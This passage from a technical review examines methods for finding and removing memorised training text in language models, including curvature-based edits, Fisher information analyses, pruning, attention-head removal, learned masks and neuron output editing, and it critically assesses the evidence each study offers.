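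Most of the selective effect probably comes from the training objective, since tuning all the weights spared the control text almost as well as tuning only the selected ones. The penalty $D$ has zero gradient at the original weights, where the two models are identical, so the choice of weights depended only on the memorised passages. The control text had an effect only once training began.

The random selection shows that the choice of weights mattered. Adam, the training method, scales its steps so that weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. The random weights could therefore change about as much as the high-gradient weights, yet recall hardly fell. But a large gradient means that a small change to the weight has a large effect. The experiment shows that high-gradient weights are an efficient place to intervene, but it doesn't show that they hold any of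 the text.

The evidence about head 2 is also indirect. The head attended more to tokens that were rarer in the corpus (the correlation between frequency and attention was −0.97). Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might use a passage's rare words to look up the rest. However, they measured the correlation over 1,000 passages in general, so the head may attend to rare words in any text. Activation patching pointed to other components. Stoehr and colleagues based their case for the head on gradients and attention patterns, whereas Eichin and colleagues deleted a first-layer head in Pythia and measured the loss of recall.

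### Dividing a weight matrix by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, a paper from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) averaged curvature over a large sample of ordinary training text instead of starting from individual passages. They then looked for memorisation in the directions where the average was low.

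The Hessian is too large to store even for a single weight matrix of this model. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces it with two much smaller matrices.

The first step is to run the model on sample text, about 20 million tokens in this case. At each token, a weight matrix $W$ receives an input vector $a$, and the backward pass gives the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Averaging over tokens gives

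$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

$A$ records which inputs are often large together, and $G$ records which combinations of outputs the loss is sensitive to. For $G$, Merullo and colleagues computed the loss on a token sampled from the model's own predictions, as the definition of Fisher information requires, so the calculation needs no labels.

The slope of the loss with respect to $W$ at one token is $ga^\top$, so the Fisher information is an average of products of $gg^\top$ and $aa^\top$. K-FAC replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

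$$F \approx G \otimes A.$$

This would be exact if inputs and gradients varied independently. They generally don't, but the approximation makes the next step easy. Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ the eigenvectors of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$. Each pair gives a component $u_i v_j^\top$ of the same shape as $W$, with curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The original matrix is a weighted sum of these components:

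$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j.$$

The edit ranks the components by curvature, keeps the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest. Suppose that $G$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and $A$ has eigenvalues 9 and 1. The four components then have curvatures 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. A 60% threshold would keep only the first component, which has 72% of the total, and a 90% threshold would keep the first two.

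The ranking ignores the coefficients $C_{ij}$. Under the same approximation, deleting a component raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\lambda_i\mu_j C_{ij}^2$. Deleting a component with curvature 1 and coefficient 6 would raise the loss by 18, while deleting one with curvature 9 and coefficient 1 would raise it by 4.5, yet the edit would delete the first component before the second. The edit selects directions in which small noise does little harm and then makes a large change along them. The two blocks compared earlier show how different the effects of noise and deletion can be.

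Before editing anything, Merullo and colleagues checked whether the ranking was related to memorisation in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. At the MLP input in layer 22, memorised passages activated the bottom half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, and ordinary text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly than memorised passages. Both kinds of text evidently activate directions across the whole range, in somewhat different proportions.

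### Sharp for one text, flat on average

MoPe relied on the hypothesis that the loss curves more sharply around texts the model was trained on, and Merullo and colleagues cite several studies that found high curvature at memorised examples. Both concern the curvature for a single text, so they are compatible with removing memorised text by deleting directions in which the loss is flat on average over many texts.

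Suppose a model has memorised 100 texts, and the loss on each has a curvature of 50 along a private direction that does not affect the loss on the other 99. The loss on every text also has a curvature of 2 along a shared direction, for example one used for grammar. For any one text, the private direction is 25 times as sharp as the shared one. When the loss is averaged over all 100 texts, each private direction has a curvature of only 50/100 = 0.5, while the shared direction still has a curvature of 2, so the shared direction is now four times as sharp as any private one.

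Suppose a model has memorised 100 texts, each with its own private direction in the weights, and all the texts also use one shared direction. If each private direction has a curvature of 0.5 when averaged over the texts, the private directions add 100 × 0.5 = 50 to the trace, while the shared direction adds only 2. An edit that keeps the highest-curvature directions, up to 60% of the total curvature, would then keep the shared direction and 59 of the private ones. To remove nearly all the memorised text, the edit needs shared directions to have most of the curvature. This is plausible if most training text is not memorised. With 9,900 further texts that use only the shared direction, the average curvature of each private direction falls to 0.005, so the private directions add only 0.5 to the trace and the shared direction still adds 2. Keeping 60% of the curvature would then delete every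 private direction.

Merullo and colleagues write that private directions "largely cancel in the average", but Fisher information can't be negative along any direction, so the contributions are diluted rather than cancelled. The explanation also doesn't require memorised texts to be individually sharp, because a direction that only one text in 10,000 uses will be flat on average even if that text's curvature along it is moderate.

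The evidence for sharpness at individual examples is weaker than it looks. Two of the studies that Merullo and colleagues cite measured curvature with respect to the input, such as the pixels of an image, not the weights. They say in a footnote that the distinction isn't important for their point. It may matter for language models, because the loss on a passage that the model predicts with near certainty can have almost no curvature in the weights, as in the earlier example with a margin of 10.

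*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) supports the idea of private directions with a different argument. It treats memorisation as fitting components of the data that are uncorrelated with the main signal, and cites earlier findings that memorised examples correspond to mutually orthogonal Hessian directions. Its theory predicts that training can easily reverse what a model learned along such directions. However, the paper cautions that verbatim recall in language models may involve additional mechanisms, for which it identifies no existing theory.

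### Recall after the edit

Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer OLMo-2, and kept 60% of the curvature. They tested two kinds of memorised text. For training passages, the model had to produce 48 tokens from a 64-token prompt, and for famous quotations, it had to produce the last eight tokens. They did not use the quotations to choose the settings or train the methods.

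The comparison included two other edits, BalancedSubnet and truncated singular value decomposition (SVD). BalancedSubnet uses a list of passages to learn which weights to switch off. Truncated SVD splits a matrix into components and keeps the largest, without using any text.

| Model | Edit | Training passages recalled | Quotations recalled | Perplexity on The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
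| 7 billion | K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 7 billion | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 7 billion | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 1 billion | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1 billion | K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| 1 billion | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |
| 1 billion | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |

The two columns of recall are not comparable, because eight tokens are much easier to get right than 48. Comparing the methods on the same quotations is more informative. On the larger model, BalancedSubnet removed nearly all the training passages but left 60% of the quotations intact, while the K-FAC edit left 16% of them. Low-curvature components therefore matter for many memorised texts that nobody had listed in advance. Even when Merullo and colleagues accepted continuations that were 75% similar, the K-FAC edit left only 9% of the training passages and 24% of the quotations,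 so small deviations from the exact wording do not explain the result.

The K-FAC edit raised perplexity by 20%, an increase of 0.18 in average loss per token. Deleting Pythia's first-layer head damaged control text slightly more and left about 9% of the passages extractable. The models and texts differ, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that the K-FAC edit is more selective, though not by a large margin. A closer test would use unmemorised passages of the same kind and count how many tokens of the model's original continuation remain after the edit, as Stoehr and colleagues did for their control set.

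Some memorised texts survived the edit. In sample outputs, the edited 7-billion-parameter model still completed the opening of the United States Constitution and a parable from the Gospel of Matthew. It continued the first line of *Harry Potter* with "Privet Drive, London, were proud to say that they", where the only error is the added "London". If the averaging explanation is right, texts that appear in very many documents should be harder to remove, because their directions are less specific to them. The samples don't settle this, since the same edit broke the witches' chant from *Macbeth*. A simple test would be to sort the results by how many copies of each text are in the training data.

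### Arithmetic and rare facts

The edit affected some abilities much more than others. The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95% to 106% of its original accuracy on the logical reasoning tasks that Merullo and colleagues highlight, and 93% to 99% on open-book questions, where the prompt contains the source text. It kept 74% to 86% on closed-book questions, which it has to answer from its weights, and 66% to 74% on mathematics.

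The losses in mathematics seem to come mainly from calculation. In one problem, the model had to find the total number of sheep in three cities. The original and edited models both found, in identical words, that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but the original model added these to get 260 and the edited one got 220. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, accuracy on mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy on computer science went from 26.1% to 26.3%.

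The full results are more mixed than the summary. Among 27 reasoning tasks, the K-FAC edit raised accuracy on Boolean expressions from 76.4% to 81.2%, but lowered it on following directions from 70.8% to 62.4% and on counting objects from 62.4% to 39.6%. BalancedSubnet also damaged counting, but it lowered accuracy on multi-step arithmetic only from 29.2% to 27.2%, whereas the K-FAC edit lowered it to 11.6%. Suppressing memorised text therefore does not always damage arithmetic.

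Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on naming a country's largest city changed by only a few points, while accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value. The ordering of facts by rarity is approximate, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Still, averaging should produce this pattern, because a fact that appears in few texts adds little to the average curvature, whether the model stores it as a memorised sentence or in a more general form.

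Arithmetic is harder to explain. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the work, compares the model's arithmetic to people's reliance on memorised multiplication tables. In their paper, Merullo and colleagues more cautiously write that the low-curvature directions could instead contain precise mechanisms for calculation. In either case, these directions are not specific to verbatim memorisation, because low average curvature identifies weights that the model seldom uses or that have little effect when it does.

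### How much depends on curvature

Plain truncation by size is the comparison hardest to reconcile with the curvature explanation. On the 7-billion-parameter model, truncation left 17.5% of the quotations and K-FAC left 16.1%. With 512 quotations, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Truncation did slightly better on the training passages and on perplexity, and it used no gradients or sample text.

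On the 1-billion-parameter model, K-FAC left 12 percentage points fewer of the quotations at a slightly lower perplexity, a difference too large to be chance. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two methods may partly coincide, because a matrix may be most sensitive to the combinations of inputs that occur most strongly, but they didn't test this directly. Deleting random components until perplexity reached the same level would also show how much any ordering adds.

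The best truncation edited layer 21, while the best K-FAC edit changed layers 23 to 25. The two edits had nearly the same effect. Recall therefore appears to depend on both sets of layers, and neither result identifies a single layer that holds the text.

The choice of layers also weakens the claim that the method works without labels. Merullo and colleagues tried many combinations of up to three layers, keeping 60% to 90% of the curvature, and judged them partly by how well they suppressed known memorised passages. Only the ranking of components within a layer did not use these passages. They acknowledge this and hope that a better understanding will let researchers choose layers in advance.

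Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back. In their own test, shifting the prompts doubled the average run of correct tokens from 6.6 to 13.3, so the edited model still held parts of the passages that the original prompts did not bring out. Goodfire calls the method "not yet mature" and says that it can be heavy-handed. Estimates of the lowest curvatures may also be numerically unreliable, though Merullo and colleagues don't think this affects the edit.

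### Fisher information in smaller networks

No one seems to have independently replicated the OLMo-2 results on another large language model yet. The closest published tests use image classifiers and very small transformers, where a wrong label gives a clearer measure of memorisation than a quotation does.

Merullo and colleagues ran one such test on a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. They trained it on images, 10% of which had random labels, then used curvature to edit its first and last layers. After the edit, the model gave the assigned wrong label for 3.5% of the mislabelled images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Truncation by size removed as many wrong labels but recovered fewer true ones (58.9%) and raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%, so curvature had a clearer advantage here than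 in the larger language model.

*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* uses the exact Fisher information of each layer, so its results do not depend on the K-FAC approximation. Besides the experiment with memorised noise images, it includes one on a classifier trained with 10% wrong labels. Keeping only the sharpest directions in the first layer reduced accuracy on the wrong labels more than on the correct ones.

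In a late layer, the sharpest directions favoured the true classification task when the Fisher information came only from correctly labelled images. The separation was weaker when the sample included mislabelled images. Across the whole network at once, it disappeared. This could be a problem for language models, because the sample text for K-FAC comes from the training data, and nobody can remove every memorised passage from it. Memorised text may make up too little of the sample to matter, but the OLMo-2 experiments don't test this.

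The study also measured how many examples use each direction. If example $i$ contributes curvature $c_i$ along a direction, the participation ratio over $n$ examples is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i c_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

In the example with 100 texts, the shared direction scores 1 and each private direction scores 0.01. In the first layer of the network with noise images, photographs dominated the sharpest directions and noise images dominated the flattest, as the averaging explanation predicts. In the network with wrong labels, mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed in a constant ratio from the sharpest directions to the flattest, so the mislabelled images were not concentrated in any part of the range, even though deleting the flat directions harmed performance on them more.

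A further experiment tried to remove single memories by computing the Fisher information for one image and deleting its sharpest directions. Deleting the top nine for a mislabelled image usually had little effect on the other mislabelled images, with their accuracy at 99.8%, so these directions were almost specific to that image. Doing the same for a noise image cut accuracy on the noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while the equivalent test with photographs barely reduced accuracy. The noise images therefore shared some of the weights that the network used to memorise them. Repeating the experiment on a language model, with one memorised passage at a time, would show whether verbatim text behaves more like the mislabelled images or the noise images.

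A small transformer trained on regression problems gave a result closer to language modelling. Each prompt contained worked examples of a linear rule, and the model had to apply the rule to a new input. It first learned to infer unfamiliar rules, then lost some of this ability as it memorised the limited set in its training data. Keeping only the sharpest directions in the second block's MLP restored about half of the lost ability but reduced performance on the memorised rules. The same edit to that block's attention weights only made the model worse.

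The study includes a linear model that suggests why useful knowledge disappears along with memorised text. Each training example has $r$ informative features and $d$ random "barcode" features, which identify the example without being any use for prediction. With $n$ examples and some wrong labels, the fitted model uses the barcodes to reproduce the errors, so deleting the barcode features after training reduces the expected error on new examples. In a real network nobody knows which features are barcodes, and an edit has to rank directions by their measured strength. The barcode features have a variance of 1, and an informative feature blends in with them if its variance is below

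$$1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}.$$

With 250 barcode features and $n - r = 1{,}000$, this threshold is 1.5. Deletion will partly remove a weak but useful feature below the threshold along with the noise. When few labels are wrong, the model does best with no deletion. Deletion could likewise partly remove rare facts from a language model, although the linear model is far too simple to confirm this. The study warns that the separation between layers may be qualitatively different in larger models, and that it ignores interactions between layers.

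### Curvature and copied images

Even where curvature tracks memorisation well on average, it may not identify individual memorised examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The researchers trained six models on between 128 and 4,096 photographs, and two on 128 and 10,240 images of faces respectively. At intervals they generated 10,000 images and counted an image as memorised if it was much closer to its nearest training image than to the second nearest.

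They measured curvature as the sum of the squared entries of the loss Hessian with respect to the pixels. Pixel curvature is related to curvature with respect to the first-layer weights, because those weights multiply the pixels directly and changing either can have a similar effect on the output. Pixel curvature contains no information about which later weights are involved.

Average curvature over the training images rose along with the share of generated images that were copies, but it had started rising before any copying began, so the rise was not a useful warning. The gap between curvature on training images and on held-out images was a better sign, since it opened when copying started to accelerate. Loss on the held-out images kept falling throughout and gave no warning.

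When the model began to memorise training images, the individual images it copied had higher curvature than those it did not. Later, when it copied every training image but some much more often than others, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it. A score that separates memorised from unmemorised examples early in training can therefore fail later to show which memorised examples the model copies most often.

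Sule and colleagues propose a counterfactual measure for a single image, the change in loss when that image is left out of training. They prove an upper bound on this change. Under heavy overfitting, the bound's main term is $\frac{3}{2}\kappa d^2$ plus a constant, where $\kappa$ is the image's curvature in a model trained without it and $d$ is its distance from the nearest remaining training image. As a check, they removed the ten most copied images and retrained. Curvature roughly followed the change in loss until the models were highly overfitted. They describe the bound as a plausibility argument, since it relies on many assumptions and the constant may be large.

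Comparing curvature between two models may give a better signal than measuring it in one. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) subtracts a less-trained model's curvature from a later model's, coordinate by coordinate, to find the memorised parts of an image. This worked on the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, with version 2.0 as the baseline, although version 2.0 had also memorised images. The proposed explanation is that curvature reflecting the ordinary structure of the data levels off early in training, while memorisation continues to sharpen the loss, so subtraction removes much of the curvature the two models share.

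The method shows which parts of an image are memorised, but not where in the network they are stored. A version for weights would compute the Fisher information for a passage at an early checkpoint of Pythia or OLMo and subtract it from that of the final model. It would then test whether removing the weight directions whose curvature increased most stops the model from recalling the passage without harming its performance on control text.

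## Pruning: deleting weights, neurons and attention heads

Pruning sets selected weights, neurons or attention heads to zero, usually to make a model smaller or faster. Some researchers study memorisation by deleting whatever seems least important to the model in general, then checking whether the model still reproduces training text, so any loss of recall is a side effect. Others use memorised passages to choose what to delete, hoping to find the weights that recall depends on.

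### Deleting the smallest weights

The simplest method is magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero. Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning as a Defense*, a workshop paper, applied it to five Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They deleted 10% or 15% of the weights in the smallest model and 35% or 45% in the largest, because small models tolerate less pruning. They then tested extraction on 5,000 training sequences, with prompts of 50 to 500 tokens. These are the results for the largest model, averaged over the two levels of pruning:

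| Where they pruned | Sequences extracted | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.2% | 7.42 |
| Every matrix, by the same share | 1.6% | 8.06 |
| Wherever the smallest weights were | 1.4% | 8.20 |
| Attention only | 0.8% | 10.79 |
| First quarter of the layers | 1.2% | 8.79 |
| Last quarter of the layers | 1.0% | 8.33 |

Gupta and colleagues infer from the attention result that attention layers store a considerable amount of information. But pruning attention also raised perplexity the most, so it may just have damaged the model more than the other pruning patterns did.

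In four of the five models, pruning the last quarter of the layers left fewer extractable sequences than pruning the first quarter, and also resulted in lower perplexity. The difference in extractable sequences is small, about 10 out of 5,000 even in the largest model. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the main results and the appendix disagree on this comparison.

The extraction rates look unreliable. The rate for the unpruned model with 410 million parameters is about 1.5% of sequences in one set of experiments and 0.5% in the other, a gap too large to be due to chance. The rates also hardly change between prompts of 50 and 500 tokens, whereas Carlini and colleagues extracted far more with longer prompts.

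Gupta and colleagues recommend pruning as a defence against membership inference, although they tested only extraction. *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks* (Shang, Wang and colleagues) reports that pruning a network in several rounds increases memorisation and makes membership inference easier. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Pythia results, because iterative pruning usually includes more training between rounds, which could reinforce memorisation of the training data.

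### Removing redundant attention heads

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed whole attention heads that a model did not need for a benchmark. They gave each head $h$ in layer $l$ a switch, controlled by a number $\alpha_{l,h}$, and left all the weights unchanged. The head is on if $\sigma(\alpha_{l,h})$ exceeds 0.5, where $\sigma$ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. They chose the switches by minimising

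$$\max(0,\; L_{\text{gated}} - L_{\text{orig}} - \log r) + \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma(\alpha_{l,h}).$$

With $r = 1$, as in their experiments, the first term penalises any rise in the loss on benchmark text. The second adds a small penalty for each head that stays on. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so they used a straight-through estimator, which runs the model with the hard switches but updates $\alpha_{l,h}$ using the gradient of the smooth function.

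As a control, they removed the same number of heads at random, averaging over five selections. The table shows how many memorised sequences each model still reproduced for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. They measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that they also used to train the switches.

| Model | Heads removed | Recalled: unpruned | Recalled: chosen heads removed | Recalled: random heads removed | Perplexity: unpruned, chosen, random |
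|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 | 10.08, 9.16, 146.82 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 | 7.56, 7.32, 18.30 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 | 6.90, 6.73, 17.20 |

The random control shows that a fall in recall is not, by itself, evidence of where memorised text is stored. Removing 729 random heads from GPT-2-XL stopped it from reproducing 94% of the memorised sequences, more than removing the chosen heads did. Recall alone could therefore suggest that a random set of heads held the memorised text. As with rounding, exact matching magnifies the damage, because one wrong token makes the whole sequence count as not recalled. Independent errors on about 8% of tokens would account for the whole fall.

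The evidence for a selective effect is therefore perplexity, which rose about fifteenfold after random removal but fell slightly after removal of the chosen heads. In Pythia, removing the chosen heads also left fewer memorised sequences than random removal at this prompt length, but the two were about equal with 50-token prompts. The GPT-2-XL control needs checking, because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report the same counts for randomly removing 729 heads as for randomly removing 558, at all three prompt lengths.

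Lower perplexity on WikiText doesn't show that the model kept its general ability. Switching heads off can adapt a model to one kind of text, much as fine-tuning does, which could explain the improvement. The memorised sequences came from broader collections, which in Pythia's case include a lot of code. The switches trained on WikiText may have turned off heads that the model needs for all code, memorised or not. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained a second set of switches on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but they report each set's performance only on its own benchmark.

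They did take one measurement on unmemorised sequences from the training data. In the smaller Pythia model, pruning reduced the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorised sequences, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on the others. However, they averaged this gap over the generated tokens, and once the pruned model departs from the memorised passage, it generates ordinary text, where the gap is small. If it reproduced a quarter of the tokens with the original gap and generated ordinary text for the rest, the average would be about 3.60. The smaller gap could therefore be a result of failed recall rather than its cause.

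Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention heads, because the two benchmarks led to the removal of different sets of heads and both removals suppressed recall. In GPT-2-XL these sets contained 729 and 558 heads. Two unrelated sets of these sizes would share about 340 heads, so a few essential heads could easily be in both.

### Masks trained on memorised text

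Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, used memorised text to decide what to delete. To compare methods with little compute, they built TinyMem, a collection of small GPT-2-style models with 0.4 to 9.6 million parameters. They trained some on number sequences, such as one in which each number is the remainder when seven times the previous number is divided by 20,134, and others on Wikipedia text.

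They planted two kinds of artefact in the training data. For "noise", they took 1,000 sequences and shifted random entries by one. A model had memorised such a sequence if, given the original opening, it produced the altered continuation. The positions of the changes follow no rule, so the model can't predict them. For "backdoors", they followed a trigger with one token repeated over and over. A model can apply that rule to new sequences, so a backdoor is more like a learned habit than a memorised passage.

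Their best method, BalancedSubnet, learns a mask over individual weights. Each weight starts with a random score. At every step, the method deletes the $K$ weights with the highest scores, runs the model on a mixture of memorised and other sequences, and updates the scores to reduce

$$\alpha L_{\text{other}} - (1-\alpha) L_{\text{memorised}}.$$

It then restores the deleted weights and repeats the process with the new scores, again using a straight-through estimator. The result is a set of weights whose deletion raises the loss on memorised sequences but keeps it low on other sequences. A simpler version, Subnet, uses only memorised sequences.

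The table shows results for four-layer TinyMem models. Each cell gives the share of planted sequences the model still produced, followed by its accuracy on ordinary number sequences or its perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text.

| Method | Numbers, noise | Numbers, backdoor | Wikipedia, noise | Wikipedia, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 34.7%; 97.0% | 99.5%; 97.0% | 13.1%; 56.9 | 100%; 63.2 |
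| Neurons ranked by activation | 0.0%; 87.4% | 0.0%; 96.4% | 0.0%; 58.9 | 100%; 63.2 |
| Greedy | 6.0%; 95.9% | 98.6%; 96.7% | 0.0%; 70.9 | 95.1%; 105.2 |
| Second-order | 0.8%; 87.0% | 49.1%; 76.1% | 1.3%; 58.9 | 100%; 63.1 |
| Subnet | 0.8%; 92.8% | 1.1%; 61.6% | 0.0%; 60.4 | 96.8%; 109.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.1%; 96.1% | 0.0%; 96.8% | 0.0%; 57.2 | 0.0%; 71.9 |

Greedy repeatedly deletes the weight with the largest gradient on a mixture of memorised and other text. The second-order method calculates each weight's saliency on memorised text from an approximate Hessian, then deletes the weights with the highest saliency. BalancedSubnet was the only deletion method in the study that removed the Wikipedia backdoor, but it raised perplexity by 14%.

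Unlike Subnet, BalancedSubnet uses other text as well as memorised text in its search. On number sequences with a backdoor, both masks removed nearly all the planted behaviour, but accuracy on ordinary sequences was 96.8% with BalancedSubnet and 61.6% with Subnet. A search that uses only memorised text can therefore select weights that are necessary for recall but not specific to it.

The method also worked on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, where it cut recall of a list of known passages from 53.5% to 9.1% and raised perplexity from 22.0 to 23.0. Subnet cut recall to 9.9% but raised perplexity to 30.1. Greedy cut recall to 4.4%, but it raised perplexity to 32.4 and took about two hours instead of a minute and a half.

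The masks are large for what Sakarvadia and colleagues describe as precise localisation. The two mask methods deleted roughly 2% to 10% of the weights in the Pythia models. In the smaller model, that is 56 to 280 million weights, or more than 100,000 for each of the 505 passages on the list. The size also depends on the search, in which they tried proportions from 0.001% to 30% and kept the setting with the best combination of recall and perplexity. Many of the deleted weights may be irrelevant to recall. Restoring the deleted weights in groups would show how many the effect requires.

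BalancedSubnet also had more chances to do well, because its settings on Pythia were chosen from 72 combinations, compared with 24 for Subnet and one for Greedy. Its masks don't carry over well to other memorised text, as shown in the comparison with K-FAC, where it left 60% of the quotations outside its training list intact.

### Pruning that raises or lowers recall

*Controllable Memorization in LLMs via Weight Pruning* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains three types of mask, each of which deletes 30% of a model's weights. The general mask keeps the loss low on C4, a collection of web text. The recall-raising mask also keeps it low on 14,000 sequences from a benchmark of passages in The Pile. Training for the recall-lowering mask alternates between keeping the loss low on C4 and moving the loss on those sequences towards a fixed target. Without a target, training could keep raising the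 loss indefinitely and ruin the model.

They tested the masks on another 1,000 sequences from the benchmark. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, they compared the masks with three standard pruning methods.

| Weights deleted | Rise in loss, WikiText | Rise in loss, benchmark sequences | Exact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 49.4% |
| Wanda | 0.06 | 0.16 | 21.5% |
| SparseGPT | 0.08 | 0.23 | 16.2% |
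| Smallest weights | 0.30 | 0.97 | 2.6% |
| General mask | 0.14 | 1.83 | 0.3% |
| Recall-lowering mask | 0.14 | 1.69 | 0.0% |
| Recall-raising mask | 0.05 | 0.80 | 51.0% |

The general mask removed nearly all exact recall, although its training used no memorised text. Adding memorised text to the training to lower recall further made almost no difference, and the loss on the benchmark sequences was even slightly lower. So the recall-lowering mask is poor evidence that its training found weights specific to memorisation.

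Ni and colleagues suggest that the general mask reduces memorisation because it improves generalisation. On this model, however, the mask increased the loss on WikiText. It did improve WikiText results on GPT-Neo, but the unpruned GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters had a perplexity of 105, against 23 for a Pythia model of similar size, which suggests a problem with the baseline. A simpler explanation is that the mask deleted weights that weren't needed to predict C4 text, including some used for the code and other specialised text in The Pile. Unmemorised passages from The Pile would have been a better control than WikiText.

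The recall-raising mask deleted as many weights as the general mask, yet recall did not fall, so the weights it deleted are not necessary for recalling most of these sequences. The weights that the general mask deletes but the recall-raising mask keeps would be good candidates for a localisation test. In the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, the recall-raising mask increased exact recall from 45.1% to 60.3%. The mask was not trained on the test sequences, so unless near-copies were in its training set, the original model must have held most of the information needed to complete the test sequences.

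Oddly, the mask that raised recall also raised the loss on the benchmark sequences, by 0.80 in the Pythia model. This may be because the loss covers the prompts as well as the continuations, and the prompts became harder to predict while the continuations became easier.

Ni and colleagues acknowledge that some weights serve both memorisation and general ability, which makes the two hard to separate cleanly. Training a mask is also slow, taking nearly an hour and a half for a model with 125 million parameters, compared with less than five minutes for Wanda and SparseGPT.

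### Editing a neuron's output instead of deleting it

An MLP's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons, $\sum_i a_i v_i$. The activation $a_i$ is the size of neuron $i$'s response to the current text, and the output vector $v_i$ is the row of weights that determines what this response adds to the model's running calculation. Setting $v_i$ to zero removes the neuron's contribution on every text. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead changes $v_i$ so that the neuron makes one particular token less likely.

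To suppress a memorised token, the method first selects up to five layers whose MLP output strongly favours that token. In each layer, it takes the five neurons whose contributions are closest to the layer's output vector. It keeps a neuron only if the token is among the 50 that the neuron's output vector promotes or suppresses most. It then edits the remaining neurons, aiming for a contribution to the token's score that is negative and 20 times as large as before, while changing other tokens' scores as little as possible.

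These scores are linked, so the edit achieves only a fraction $c$ of the requested change, where $c$ depends on the token. A positive contribution is multiplied by $1-21c$. With $c = 0.2$ the factor is −3.2, so the neuron now lowers the token's score by 3.2 times as much as it had raised it. Deleting the neuron would only have reduced its contribution to zero.

The main version makes up to five such edits across a passage, at the positions with the most predicted suppression relative to the size of the weight change. Hakimi and colleagues tested it on 634 passages that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model reproduced closely for 20 tokens. They counted a passage as recovered if any of 21 attempts, using greedy decoding and other decoding methods, came close to the original.

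| Change to the weights | Reproduced under greedy decoding | Recovered in any of 21 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the selected neurons | 14.5% | 24.5% |
| Set the selected neurons' output to zero | 49.8% | 71.9% |
| Edit random neurons in the same layers | 99.5% | 100% |

The directed edit is clearly better than deletion at suppressing a passage, but deletion is the better test of localisation. An edited neuron can outweigh other neurons that still promote the memorised token, so the edit can stop recall even if the neuron was never necessary. When Hakimi and colleagues deleted the same neurons, 72% of the passages remained recoverable, so these few neurons were not necessary for recalling most passages.

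The random control is also weaker than it looks, because it matched the number of edits but not their size. The requested change is proportional to the neuron's existing effect on the token, which is usually tiny for a random neuron.

About 91% of the edits were in the last eight of the model's 32 layers, and 44% were in the final one. This is expected, because the method looks for neurons with a direct effect on the next token. It finds where the model produces that token, which may be far from the weights that recognise the passage.

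The edits also damaged predictions outside the passages. Hakimi and colleagues collected other contexts in which the unedited model correctly predicted one of the target tokens. Five edits per passage made 19% of these predictions wrong, and 20 edits made 53% wrong. General benchmark scores changed by less than 0.4 percentage points after five edits, so they barely reflected this damage. A good control set for this kind of experiment needs ordinary passages in which the same tokens come next.

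The damage also accumulated. Perplexity, initially 16.6, rose by 1.3 after edits for 50 passages. After 100 passages, the rise averaged 53 across three orderings of the same edits and ranged from 1.5 to 108. REVS, a rival method that makes about 75 times as many updates per passage, left 32% of the 634 passages recoverable but did much less damage after 100 passages. It also suppressed more passages on the three other models in the study.

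### Single weights that break the whole model

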